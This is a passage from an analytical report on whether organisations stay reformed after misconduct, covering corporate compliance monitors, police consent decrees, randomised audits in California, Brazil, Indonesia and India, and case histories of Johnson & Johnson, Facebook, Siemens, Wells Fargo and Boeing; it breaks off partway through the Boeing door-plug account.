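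After the monitors left, recorded violations rose again, although the estimate for inspections was still about 20% lower. This counts against the explanation that violations had fallen because there were fewer inspections, since recorded violations should then have stayed low. Monitors may also uncover violations that nobody would otherwise have found, in which case the true reduction was larger than the recorded one.

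### Talk of compliance

To learn how monitors reduce violations, Gallo and colleagues looked for changes in what managers said on calls with investors about company results. They concentrated on transcripts of the question-and-answer part, which is harder to script, and used software to measure how often speakers mentioned words related to ethics and compliance. While a monitor was in place, this measure rose by 24% to 28% relative to companies without one.

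The paper reports that the improvement disappeared after the monitor left, but its estimates don't show a decline. The measure was 0.26 to 0.31 points higher during the monitorship and 0.27 to 0.34 points higher afterwards. The later estimates are less precise, so they no longer differ significantly from zero. The talk may have continued while the violations returned, which would be decoupling.

Gallo and colleagues also tested whether the change in talk explained the fall in violations, and they conclude that it did. But the effect they report is very small and positive, when a reduction in violations should make it negative. Executives with a monitor on site also have an obvious reason to mention compliance, whether or not anyone in the company behaves differently.

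About a quarter of the monitors had done the job before. Compliance talk at their companies improved more and stayed higher after they left. Longer monitorships were also associated with lasting improvement. These are the most encouraging results in the study, but neither experience nor length was significantly associated with the number of violations. With so few monitored companies, the test could have missed a real effect.

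The result on length has another weakness. Companies that later had long monitorships were already talking more about compliance after the misconduct ended and before the agreement began, so the monitor can't have caused that.

### What a monitor costs

Gallo and colleagues put the cost of a typical monitorship at $30 million to $50 million, about 2% of a company's average annual profit. A monitor working full time for 31 months at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour would account for $8 million to $11 million of that cost, and the monitor's team for most of the rest. Some monitorships cost far more. The commodities company Glencore paid $142 million for two monitors in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025).

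Companies may also become more cautious. Those with monitors spent less on research during the agreement, relative to the comparison group, and applied for fewer patents afterwards. The paper reports a fall of 43 patents, but the underlying estimate works out as 43%. The value of the patents, measured by share price reactions, fell by 56%. Both results are only marginally significant. If they are real, they may help explain the rebound, because managers who think strict compliance is holding back new products have a reason to relax it once the monitor leaves.

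Paying for a monitor is weak evidence of a company's intentions when prosecutors impose one, because the company had little choice. Hiring an independent checker without an order, and letting that person publish the results, is stronger evidence.

### Two readings of the rebound

If violations return after a monitor leaves, the monitor may have deterred them only while present, as a speed camera does. Or the monitor may have been changing the company's habits but left before the new ones had settled.

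If monitors reduce violations only by being present, violations should fall soon after the monitor arrives and rise soon after the monitor leaves, however long the monitorship lasted. Occasional unannounced checks should then keep violations down for as long as the checks continue. If monitors help companies form better habits, the improvement should grow year by year, and companies should keep more of it after a long monitorship than after a short one.

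If the first reading is right, overbilling at the car-repair chain would return when the test cars stopped, whether they had run for one year or five. If the second is right, managers would gradually learn to check the photographs themselves and promote people who bill honestly, so after five years the chain might no longer need test cars.

The evidence on violations fits the first reading better, while the results on experienced and long-serving monitors give some support to the second. The data aren't enough to tell which is right, mainly because most monitorships lasted two or three years and too few ran long enough to show what six or seven years would do.

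The end of the agreement complicates both interpretations, because prosecutors usually lose their power to revive the old charges at about the time the monitor leaves. Companies without monitors stop facing that threat too, so comparing the two groups should remove its direct effect. But the threat probably has more influence on a company whose monitor would report a breach. Some of the apparent effect of a monitor's presence may therefore come from combining monitoring with the threat of prosecution, and a monitor who stayed on after that threat ended might achieve less.

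Which interpretation a forecaster accepts matters most near the end of a monitorship. A clean record under a monitor is weak evidence of what the company will do alone. It is more reassuring if the company's own staff took over the tests well before the monitor left and were still finding and fixing problems.

### Police departments under court supervision

Outside supervision of American police departments can last much longer. Since 1994, the Justice Department has been able to sue departments that show a pattern of unconstitutional policing. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, a reform agreement that a judge enforces, usually with the help of a monitor. *Police Reform by Decree* (2023), a report from the police advocacy group LELDF, ranks consent decrees as the most onerous arrangement, since only a judge can end one. The least onerous is a letter of advice from the Justice Department.

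A corporate monitorship usually ends on a fixed date, while a police consent decree ends when a judge finds that the department has complied. If monitors fail because they leave too early, police reforms should last longer than corporate ones. Chicago agreed to its decree in 2019, after a federal investigation. The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* treats the city as a test of whether supervision can change a large department with long-standing problems.

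Studies of police supervision have mostly looked at lawsuits, killings and crime:

- **Lawsuits.** Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) studied civil rights suits against 23 departments, and estimated that federal intervention reduced them by between 23% and 36%.
- **Killings.** Li Sian Goh (2020), who is not the author of the accounting study, used a difference-in-differences design and found about 29% fewer killings by police under agreements with a court-appointed monitor. But another comparison of departments, using deaths from 2000 to 2016, gives little evidence that decrees aimed at the use of force reduced killings.
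- **Crime.** Devi and Fryer (2020) found that crime fell after most federal and state investigations. In five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicised death, however, they estimated almost 900 additional murders and 34,000 other additional serious crimes over two years. They think the likeliest cause is that officers sharply reduced their contact with the public.

The reduction in lawsuits is roughly the same size as the reduction in violations at monitored companies. But lawsuits are an imperfect measure of misconduct, since a decree may encourage victims to sue or persuade them that they don't need to. Crime rates show a possible harm of intervention, not the amount of police misconduct. Devi and Fryer's results also concern investigations, which can begin years before a monitor arrives.

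Much less is known about what happens after a decree ends, which is when a rebound would appear. A fair study would have to allow for selection, because judges release the departments that have improved most. Those departments might keep their gains even if supervision did little to produce them. PORAC's *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), from a California police association, says that no comprehensive evaluation has shown that decrees work consistently. The association wants decrees to end sooner, but it is right that the evidence is thin.

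A different kind of court case did have lasting effects. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation on Police Killings of Civilians* found that in cities where police departments were threatened with lawsuits over hiring minority officers, police killed fewer non-white civilians in the long run. Twenty-five years after the litigation, the departments were more diverse and arrested fewer non-white people. These cases changed who worked in the department, and new officers stay after a case ends. By the same logic, a monitor's work may last longer if it changes whom a company hires and promotes than if it adds a procedure that managers can later drop.

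### American policy on monitors from 2008 to 2026

Monitors became more common after 2003, when the Justice Department gave prosecutors new guidance on charging companies. In 2008 Craig Morford, then the acting deputy attorney general, wrote the first detailed rules on choosing monitors. Under his memo, prosecutors had to weigh the benefits of a monitor against the cost and the disruption to the business, but they largely decided for themselves when a company needed one.

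Later officials kept that basic test but changed the emphasis. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, head of the Criminal Division, wrote that many corporate cases would not need a monitor. Monaco's memos of 2021 and 2022 made prosecutors more willing to impose one, depending on the case. Polite (2023) updated the selection rules in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* but described their substance as "much the same" as Benczkowski's.

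In 2025 Galeotti went further, telling prosecutors to consider whether repeat misconduct would seriously harm American interests, whether another regulator could supervise the company, and how good its compliance programme already was. They must also ask whether new controls have been in place long enough to show that they work. Imdieke's finding that hasty repairs failed more often supports asking this.

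In a companion memo, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (2025), Galeotti limited agreements to three years except in "exceedingly rare cases" and announced a review of every existing monitorship. The limit makes it harder to learn whether longer monitorships would have more lasting effects.

The Criminal Division imposed no monitors in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn. The nearest equivalent was a compliance consultant at Boeing. Boeing chooses the consultant, with the Justice Department's approval, and can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The consultant observes Boeing's own tests, while a monitor typically runs separate ones. Gallo and colleagues' results don't show whether this weaker form of oversight reduces violations.

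The department-wide policy of March 2026 also spares some companies a monitor, as the law firm Robins Kaplan notes.

### Whether the early endings provide a new test

The department has also ended some monitorships early. In March 2025 it released Glencore from both of its monitors, more than a year ahead of schedule according to Nicodemus in *Glencore compliance monitorships ended early by DOJ*. By September it had released the bank NatWest and the shipbuilder Austal USA, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was negotiating to drop its monitor, according to PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement*.

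The department decided case by case which companies would lose their monitors, after hearing from the companies and the monitors, so the government's change of mind only resembles an experiment. If the department released the companies that had made the most progress, they may behave well for reasons unrelated to losing the monitor. NatWest's monitorship had only months left. According to CryptoSlate's *Binance approaches deal with DOJ to drop outside monitor*, both NatWest and Austal USA accepted stricter reporting requirements in exchange, so they remained under some supervision.

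The early endings also do little to show which of the two readings of the rebound is right, because both predict more violations when a monitor leaves early. Extending some monitorships well beyond three years would distinguish them, since only the second reading predicts that the extra time would make the improvement last.

It would be more useful to compare companies that settled shortly before the change of policy and got a monitor with similar companies that settled shortly afterwards and did not. The timing of an election has little to do with a company's character, so this would remove much of the selection effect. But there would be few companies to compare, because prosecutors made only 14 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements in 2025. Gallo and colleagues had 59 monitored companies, and their main estimate of the reduction still had a plausible range of 6% to 37%.

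Police departments may provide a cleaner test. In March 2025, The Marshall Project (2025) counted eight agencies, including those in Memphis and Phoenix, where federal investigators had found civil rights violations but that had no consent decree yet. Minneapolis and Louisville had signed decrees that still needed a judge's approval, and the Justice Department later cancelled both, as ClickOnDetroit's *How federal consent decrees have been used in police reform* reports. These ten departments escaped supervision largely because the presidential administration changed, not because they had improved. Researchers could compare them with departments whose decrees began a few years earlier, although some of the ten may reform under local pressure.

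Federal enforcement has weakened since 2025, so any test that covers these years will need measures that don't depend on it. The decline won't affect companies with and without monitors equally if it is steepest for offences such as foreign bribery, which accounted for nearly half of the monitors in Gallo and colleagues' sample. Workplace injuries and toxic releases would be safer measures than fines, because companies have to report them whether or not anyone brings a case.

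## Randomised audits and inspections

Assigning audits and inspections by lottery removes the selection effects that complicate comparisons of companies with and without monitors. Researchers have studied such lotteries for workplaces in California, towns in Brazil, road projects in Indonesia and factories in India. Conduct improved in all four places, though mostly by modest amounts. The lotteries determined who was checked or how, and were unrelated to how quickly anyone reversed course.

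### What a lottery removes

In an earlier invented example, companies that reversed quickly reoffended less than slow ones only because more of them had an easy problem. If a coin toss had decided which companies reversed quickly, each group would have had about 50 companies with an easy problem and 50 with a hard one, and about 25% of each group would have reoffended.

Random assignment also balances differences that nobody has thought to measure, such as how honest the managers are. One group might still get 55 easy problems and the other 45 by chance, but much larger gaps are rare, and statistical tests allow for them.

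Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has been hurt there, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others even if inspections improve safety. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), on trials of American workplace inspections, warns that non-randomised comparisons can give highly inaccurate results even after researchers match the two groups or adjust for differences between them.

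### One visit from a safety inspector

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The research found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or wages.

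The two figures imply that the average cost of a reported injury fell by about 19%, which suggests that the workplaces became safer and that employers weren't simply discouraging workers from reporting injuries. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would have raised the average cost of the rest. This is only a rough check, because a few very serious injuries can dominate the costs.

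The California result is an average over all the inspected workplaces, and those with poor records may respond differently. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied a federal programme that targeted workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff comes close to assigning inspections at random. In the working-paper version, an inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer per 100 full-time workers. The effect was strongest at manufacturing workplaces outside the worst tenth for injuries. Inspections can therefore reduce injuries at workplaces with poor records, though perhaps less at the very worst.

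### Brazilian towns that auditors visited twice

Since 2003, Brazil's Office of the Comptroller-General has selected towns by lottery and audited their use of federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one to two weeks in each town, checking accounts and visiting building sites. The office publishes the findings online and sends them to the police and prosecutors.

Some towns have been audited more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used these repeat audits to test whether an audit changes later conduct. Across 983 audits between 2006 and 2013, they compared towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. Both groups underwent the same kind of audit, so the study largely avoids the problem that some offenders attract more scrutiny than others.

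Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts, such as fake receipts and rigged contracts, in towns that had been audited before (plausible range about 2% to 13%). Mismanagement, such as badly stored supplies, did not clearly change. The effect on corruption was small, with an earlier audit preventing about four corrupt acts when a typical audit found more than fifty.

Avis and colleagues think this understates the effect, because towns also learned from audits elsewhere. In towns with their own AM radio station, each audit of a neighbouring town was associated with about 7.5% less corruption. Some towns in the comparison group had therefore probably improved too.

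Avis and colleagues found no sign that mayors had moved money into areas that the first audit had missed, or switched to other kinds of fraud. We would expect one of these changes if mayors had instead learned to hide corruption better.

They also used a mathematical model of mayors and voters to estimate why corruption fell. Fear of prosecution accounted for about 72% of the reduction and fear of losing votes for 28%. Less than 1% came from voters keeping more honest mayors in office, partly because few mayors in the sample had won re-election after an audit. Even among those few, this effect reduced corruption by only 2.4%. As with chief executives, replacing leaders seems to have mattered less than changing the risks they faced. Fear of prosecution had some basis, since an audit raised the yearly chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about a fifth, from roughly 3%.

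In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied the effect of the same audits on officials instead of mayors. They found a short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt towns, where it lasted four years. This is nearly the reverse of the result for mayors, where corruption fell and mismanagement did not. The results may differ because prosecutors and voters put more pressure on a mayor than on the staff, but the disagreement makes the 7.9% figure less secure.

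### A certain audit compared with watchful neighbours

Auditors from the capital may miss what local people can see. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested government audits and local monitoring in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Before work began, officials in some villages learned that government auditors would definitely check the project, while in the others the chance was about 4%. Separately, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms.

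To measure theft, engineers dug holes in each finished road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some material always gets lost in building, the team built four short test roads to measure how much goes missing without theft.

About 28% of the money was missing in villages that were not guaranteed an audit, compared with 19% in villages that were. The gap was smaller and less certain in one version of the analysis, but Olken concludes that guaranteed audits reduced missing money by about eight percentage points. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but the invitations and comment forms reduced missing money by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

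Villagers seemed to protect their own wages. The invitations reduced missing labour payments by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters. Customers and local groups may therefore be good at catching wrongdoing that costs them money directly but poor at catching other kinds.

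Some of the corruption may also have changed form. In villages certain to be audited, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with an overall rate of 30%. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Similarly, if the car-repair chain knew that test cars would reveal only whether mechanics had fitted a part, it might start charging for extra hours of labour.

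Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money remained unexplained. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. The threat of an audit reduced missing money most where the village head faced re-election within two years. The missing share in those villages fell to about 6%.

### Auditors whom the factories paid

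So far the checkers have worked for the government. Companies that want to prove they have reformed usually hire their own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, examined what can go wrong with this in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The system broke down in four steps:

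1. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.
2. Factories wanted a passing report and had no reason to pay for careful measurement. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.
3. Auditors often skipped measurements and made up readings just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.
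4. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% of the factories exceeded it. The auditors had been dishonest even though the rules already barred them from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licences for filing a false report.

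Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a random half of 473 factories. A lottery assigned each of these factories an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the fund also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

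The table covers all the pollutants in the second year. The last row is calculated from the study's estimates and assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Factory picks and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly over the limit | 44% | 39% |
| Readings that auditors reported as over the limit | 16% | 33% |
| Chance that a passing reading was false | 34% | 8% |

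A passing report lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34% under the old system (a likelihood ratio of 0.65), but from 39% to 8% under the new one (0.14). A passing report under the new system is by far the most reassuring sign discussed here, though it concerns pollution at the time of the visit, not a violation years later.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported violations more often when the central fund paid it, so the reform didn't work by attracting more honest auditors. The study could not test each change separately, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped.

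Factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this, and limiting their influence reduces the figure to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to lose from honest reports, since the regulator ordered or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

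So after a scandal, it matters who picks and pays the checker, and whether anyone checks the checker's work. A company that commissions a review of its own reforms from a firm it can replace is in much the same position as the factories under the old system. A corporate monitor, whom the company pays but can't dismiss, falls between the two systems. If the car-repair chain pays a firm to send the test cars, a good result is much stronger evidence when a consumer group chose the firm and repeats some of the visits.

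### After the inspectors leave

Companies with monitors seemed to slip back once the monitor had gone, but the effect of audits in Brazil did not appear to fade. Corruption was 7.8% lower in towns last audited one mayoral term earlier, and 7.4% lower in towns last audited two or more terms earlier. The second figure is uncertain, with a range from about 14% lower to 1% higher.

In Brazil, however, the auditors could always come back. Depending on the state, a town had a 9% to 26% chance of an audit in any four-year term, and mayors could not predict when one would happen. Avis and colleagues argue that an audit makes a mayor expect more audits. If so, the improvement lasts because the mayor is still worried about the next one.

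Other results are consistent with this. In 2009 the Brazilian office told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Avis and colleagues, citing an evaluation by Zamboni and Litschig, report that this warning alone reduced the share of purchases that involved waste or corruption by about 20%. In Indonesia, villages that auditors had already visited once did no better than villages still waiting for their first visit.

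In Puerto Rico, by contrast, officials could anticipate the audits. Reports released just before an election sharply reduced corruption, but the effect had disappeared by later rounds of audits, according to work by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe that Avis and colleagues describe.

The other two trials provide less evidence about whether change lasts. Pollution in Gujarat was lower about six months after the last audit visit, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken over a longer period, for instance if auditors and the engineers who checked them began to collude. In California, Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that lower compensation costs saved $355,000 per firm over five years, but the benefit could have shrunk each year during that period.

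This evidence favours the view that monitors work like speed cameras, in that expecting another check seems to affect people's conduct more than having already had one. When a company's monitor leaves, it therefore helps a forecaster to know who might still inspect the company unannounced. If a regulator still makes surprise visits, the Brazilian results give some reason to expect the improvement to last.

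### From factories and towns to companies after a scandal

Most of the people in these trials had not been through a public scandal. The Brazilian towns come closest, because auditors published their findings and local radio stations sometimes discussed them. Even there, the later audit found nearly as much corruption as a first audit would have. Exposure without a change in how the town handled money seems to have reduced corruption only a little.

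A large company is also much harder to check than any of these places. The Indonesian projects cost about $8,900 on average, and the Gujarat factories were small or medium-sized, so an auditor could examine everything that mattered. A bank with thousands of branches can follow the rules only in the ones a monitor visits. Mayors also face voters and prosecutors personally, whereas shareholders usually pay for a company's fines. Both differences suggest that the same checks would achieve less in a large company.

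Researchers could partly randomise how quickly companies make repairs. A regulator might randomly give some companies 30 days to repair a violation and others 90, then check whose repairs lasted. This would show whether rushing a repair makes it less likely to last, which the accounting studies could not establish.

An experiment that set companies' deadlines by lottery would help a regulator decide whether to set short deadlines. A forecaster would still need evidence on companies that chose their own speed, because when a lottery sets the deadline, a company's speed is not evidence about the company.

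## Five companies followed for years after a correction

Randomised trials measure the average effect of a check, while a case history shows the order of events inside one company and sometimes why a correction held or failed. A case history can't show how often corrections fail. Even if none of five randomly chosen companies had reoffended, the true rate of repeat offending could still be as high as 45%.

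This section covers Johnson & Johnson, Facebook, Siemens, Wells Fargo and Boeing because courts, regulators and the companies themselves have documented what happened for years after each correction. A company that reformed and stayed out of trouble would have left fewer documents, so the selection leans towards failure. All five companies are also very large, which gives each of them many places where misconduct can occur.

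The table's column on later violations leaves out cases that concern only conduct from before the correction, and the small workplace and environmental violations that any company of this size is fined for. It includes settlements in which the company admitted no wrongdoing.

| Company | Exposure | First reversal | What changed | Who checked | Next serious violation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
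| Johnson & Johnson | September 1982, poisoned Tylenol | 5 days: national recall | Sealed packaging | Food and Drug Administration, under new packaging rules | 1995 plea by another subsidiary; 2015 plea by the Tylenol subsidiary | Split off its Tylenol business in 2023 |
| Facebook | November 2007, Beacon | 23 days after launch: consent required | Consent rule and off switch | Nobody outside at first; a paid assessor after the 2011 settlement | 2011 privacy settlement; 2019 penalty for breaking the order | Under a revised order made in 2020 |
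| Siemens | November 2006, bribery raids | No single date; outside investigation within weeks | Leaders, controls and compliance staff | A monitor, for up to four years | 2024 plea by a former subsidiary over a 2019 bid | No second American bribery case |
| Wells Fargo | September 2016, fake accounts | 5 days: end of sales goals announced | Pay, leaders, directors and risk controls | The Federal Reserve, after an outside review | 2018 penalty over car insurance and mortgage fees | Last public consent order ended in March |
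| Boeing | March 2019, second 737 MAX crash | 10 months: simulator training advised | Safety committee, engineering structure and compliance office | Boeing reported on itself to prosecutors | 2024 finding that it had breached its DPA | Charge dismissed; non-prosecution agreement still running |

### Johnson & Johnson: a fast recall and some slow ones

On 30 September 1982, news broke that people around Chicago had died after taking Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary McNeil. Somebody had put cyanide in the capsules, killing seven people. McNeil recalled one batch immediately. On 5 October the company recalled Tylenol capsules across the country, about 31 million bottles worth more than $100 million. It soon brought them back in sealed packaging. After another poisoning killed a woman in New York State in 1986, the company stopped selling the capsules over the counter.

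Johnson & Johnson's recall of poisoned capsules is weak evidence about how companies behave after wrongdoing, although business schools teach it as a model response to a crisis. The company was the victim of the tampering, so it had no misconduct to undo and no profitable scheme to give up. A company that hides its own mistakes might still recall capsules that a stranger had poisoned.

McNeil was much slower to disclose its own later mistakes. Customers complained in 2008 that some of its medicines smelled musty, but it began recalling them only in late 2009, and the Food and Drug Administration criticised the delay in a warning letter. In 2009 McNeil used contractors to buy up defective Motrin, another painkiller, from shops without telling the public why. In 2010 it recalled more than 130 million bottles of liquid medicine for children. It pleaded guilty in 2015 to selling liquid medicines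 from a factory where metal particles had got into some batches, and agreed to pay $25 million.

These failures came more than 25 years after the 1982 recall, and James Burke, the chief executive who led the response, had retired in 1989. The recall may therefore have been more than good publicity. It may have accurately reflected how Burke's team ran the company, but given no information about the managers of 2009. Another of the group's subsidiaries, Ortho Pharmaceutical, had already pleaded guilty in 1995 to obstructing a federal investigation by destroying documents.

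### Facebook: an advertising system that never came back

Facebook launched Beacon on 6 November 2007. When users bought something, such as a cinema ticket, on a partner's website, Beacon could announce the purchase to their friends. The campaign group MoveOn started a protest on 20 November. Nine days later Facebook said it would publish nothing without the user's consent. On 5 December its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised and offered a switch to turn Beacon off.

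Facebook's reversal on Beacon changed what users' friends saw more than it changed what data Facebook could receive. Zuckerberg explained that partner sites might still send Facebook information about people who had switched Beacon off, and promised that Facebook would not store it. Facebook shut Beacon down in 2009 as part of a lawsuit settlement.

That December, Facebook made public some information that users had chosen to keep private, including their lists of friends. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, cited this among other practices in a complaint that Facebook settled in November 2011. The resulting order barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years for twenty years.

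In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users, most of whom had never used the app that collected it. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. One charge was that apps could still collect data about users' friends after Facebook had led users to think their settings prevented this.

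Facebook apologized quickly for Beacon and never brought it back. It stopped announcing people's purchases but went on to mislead them about other data.

Facebook relapsed even though its privacy programme was being checked. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for the two years to February 2017 and found its controls effective, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had the data. Facebook had hired and paid PwC, with the regulator's approval, so the arrangement had the same weakness as the Gujarat factories' pollution audits.

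The revised order created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and made Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking that order too.

### Siemens: a slow start and a broad repair

German police raided Siemens's offices on 15 November 2006. Employees had been bribing officials around the world to win contracts. The SEC later counted 4,283 payments, worth about $1.4 billion, over a period that ran to September 2007, which suggests that the raids did not stop the bribery immediately. Siemens already had written rules against bribery, so this was decoupling on a very large scale.

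In December 2006, Siemens hired an American law firm to investigate. The chairman and chief executive both left in 2007. Peter Löscher, the first outsider to run the company, took over that July and replaced much of the management board. Siemens offered an amnesty to employees who came forward with what they knew, and increased its compliance staff to more than 500.

In December 2008 Siemens pleaded guilty to American charges over its accounts and controls. It paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities, including an earlier German fine. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, then served as its monitor.

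American authorities have not brought a second foreign-bribery case against Siemens. In 2013 the company reported a cartel it had belonged to, which covered train and metro contracts in Brazil, in return for leniency. Siemens therefore has the best later record of the five on the original offence, even though police forced the correction and the company took many months to carry it out.

But a serious offence still occurred at the rebuilt company. In 2019 employees of its American energy subsidiary used competitors' confidential information in a bid for a contract to build power plants in Virginia. The purpose was again to win contracts, though the method was different. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay $104 million. Siemens had spun off its energy business in 2020, so a search for cases against Siemens itself could miss this one.

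Because Siemens changed its leaders, controls and outside supervision within about two years, its history can't show which of them stopped the bribery.

### Wells Fargo: the right cause, in one part of the bank

On 8 September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The first estimate was about two million accounts, which the bank later raised to 3.5 million. Five days after the settlement, the bank announced that it would end the sales goals in its branches. The chief executive, John Stumpf, left within five weeks, and the board promoted his deputy, Timothy Sloan.

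The bank's reversal looks quick only when measured from the settlement. The *Los Angeles Times* had described the sales pressure in December 2013, almost three years before the reversal, and the city of Los Angeles had sued in 2015.

Even so, scrapping the sales goals both reversed a policy and removed the incentive behind the fake accounts. The car-repair chain's decision to scrap its bonus on parts was similar. Later penalties were not for a return of fake accounts on that scale.

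Wells Fargo's later penalties concerned other parts of the bank. In April 2018 it agreed to pay $1 billion for charging borrowers for car insurance they didn't need and for unfairly charging mortgage customers to extend an interest-rate offer. Most of this conduct predated the reversal, but the mortgage charges continued into 2017. In 2021 the bank paid another $250 million, partly for breaking the 2018 order. In 2022 it agreed to pay $3.7 billion over car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, and some of that conduct had lasted well beyond 2016.

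Other entries on the bank's record are weak evidence that it relapsed. The deferred prosecution agreement it signed in 2020 and the $3 billion it paid were for the original sales practices. In a letter, House Financial Services Committee Democrats cited a $35 million SEC fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest, and that case is established. They also cited the consumer regulator's lawsuit over fraud on the payment network Zelle, but the regulator later dropped it.

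In February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, imposed an unusual penalty on Wells Fargo by barring it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), it would lift the limit only after Wells Fargo improved its governance and risk management and completed an outside review of the improvements. Wells Fargo (2025) says the required changes covered the board, compliance and operational risk across the company.

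The growth limit cost the bank more the longer it took to reform, whereas a fine is a fixed amount. The limit also had no fixed term, so the bank had a reason to satisfy the checker rather than wait. The Federal Reserve lifted it on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years. By then Sloan had also left, and Charlie Scharf, an outsider, had run the bank since 2019.

The Federal Reserve ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026. That left the bank without a public consent order for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). So the bank was already under at least one order while its employees were opening the fake accounts, and that was not enough to prevent the scandal. The growth limit may have worked better because it was so costly, but the bank also changed its chief executive during those years,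 and it was still incurring penalties four years after the limit began.

### Boeing: the original deception and the factory floor

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, crashed and killed 346 people. The Fifth Circuit appeals court, which later heard the victims' families in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS, a part of the flight-control system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and let it fly again in November 2020, Courthouse News reports.

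Boeing's crime was to mislead the FAA about MCAS. Two of its technical pilots gave incomplete and inaccurate information to the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new model. The group then approved lighter training that did not require a full flight simulator. Boeing first recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots in January 2020, ten months after the second crash. That was the closest it came to reversing the deception, because the deception had allowed it to avoid that training.

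Prosecutors settled the case a year later. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing paid a fine of $243.6 million, the amount it had saved by avoiding simulator training. It also agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to victims' families. The agreement records that Boeing had frustrated the investigation for its first six months.

By then Boeing had created a permanent safety committee on its board and a central safety organisation. Its engineers now reported to the chief engineer instead of to the business units, and it had introduced new rules and training for pilots who dealt with regulators. Its top leaders had also changed. Prosecutors decided against a monitor, partly because of these reforms and partly because the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it.

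On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 six minutes into its climb from Portland, Oregon. It was a door plug, which fills an unused exit, and the four bolts that should have held it were missing. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), from the federal accident investigators, traces the failure in steps:

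1. On 18 September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug to allow a repair to nearby rivets. Nobody made the required record.
2. Workers closed the plug the next day, when none of the specialists who should have done the job were on duty.
3. Because there was no record of the work, no inspector checked it.
4. Boeing delivered the aircraft, and the plug crept upwards flight by flight until it came away.

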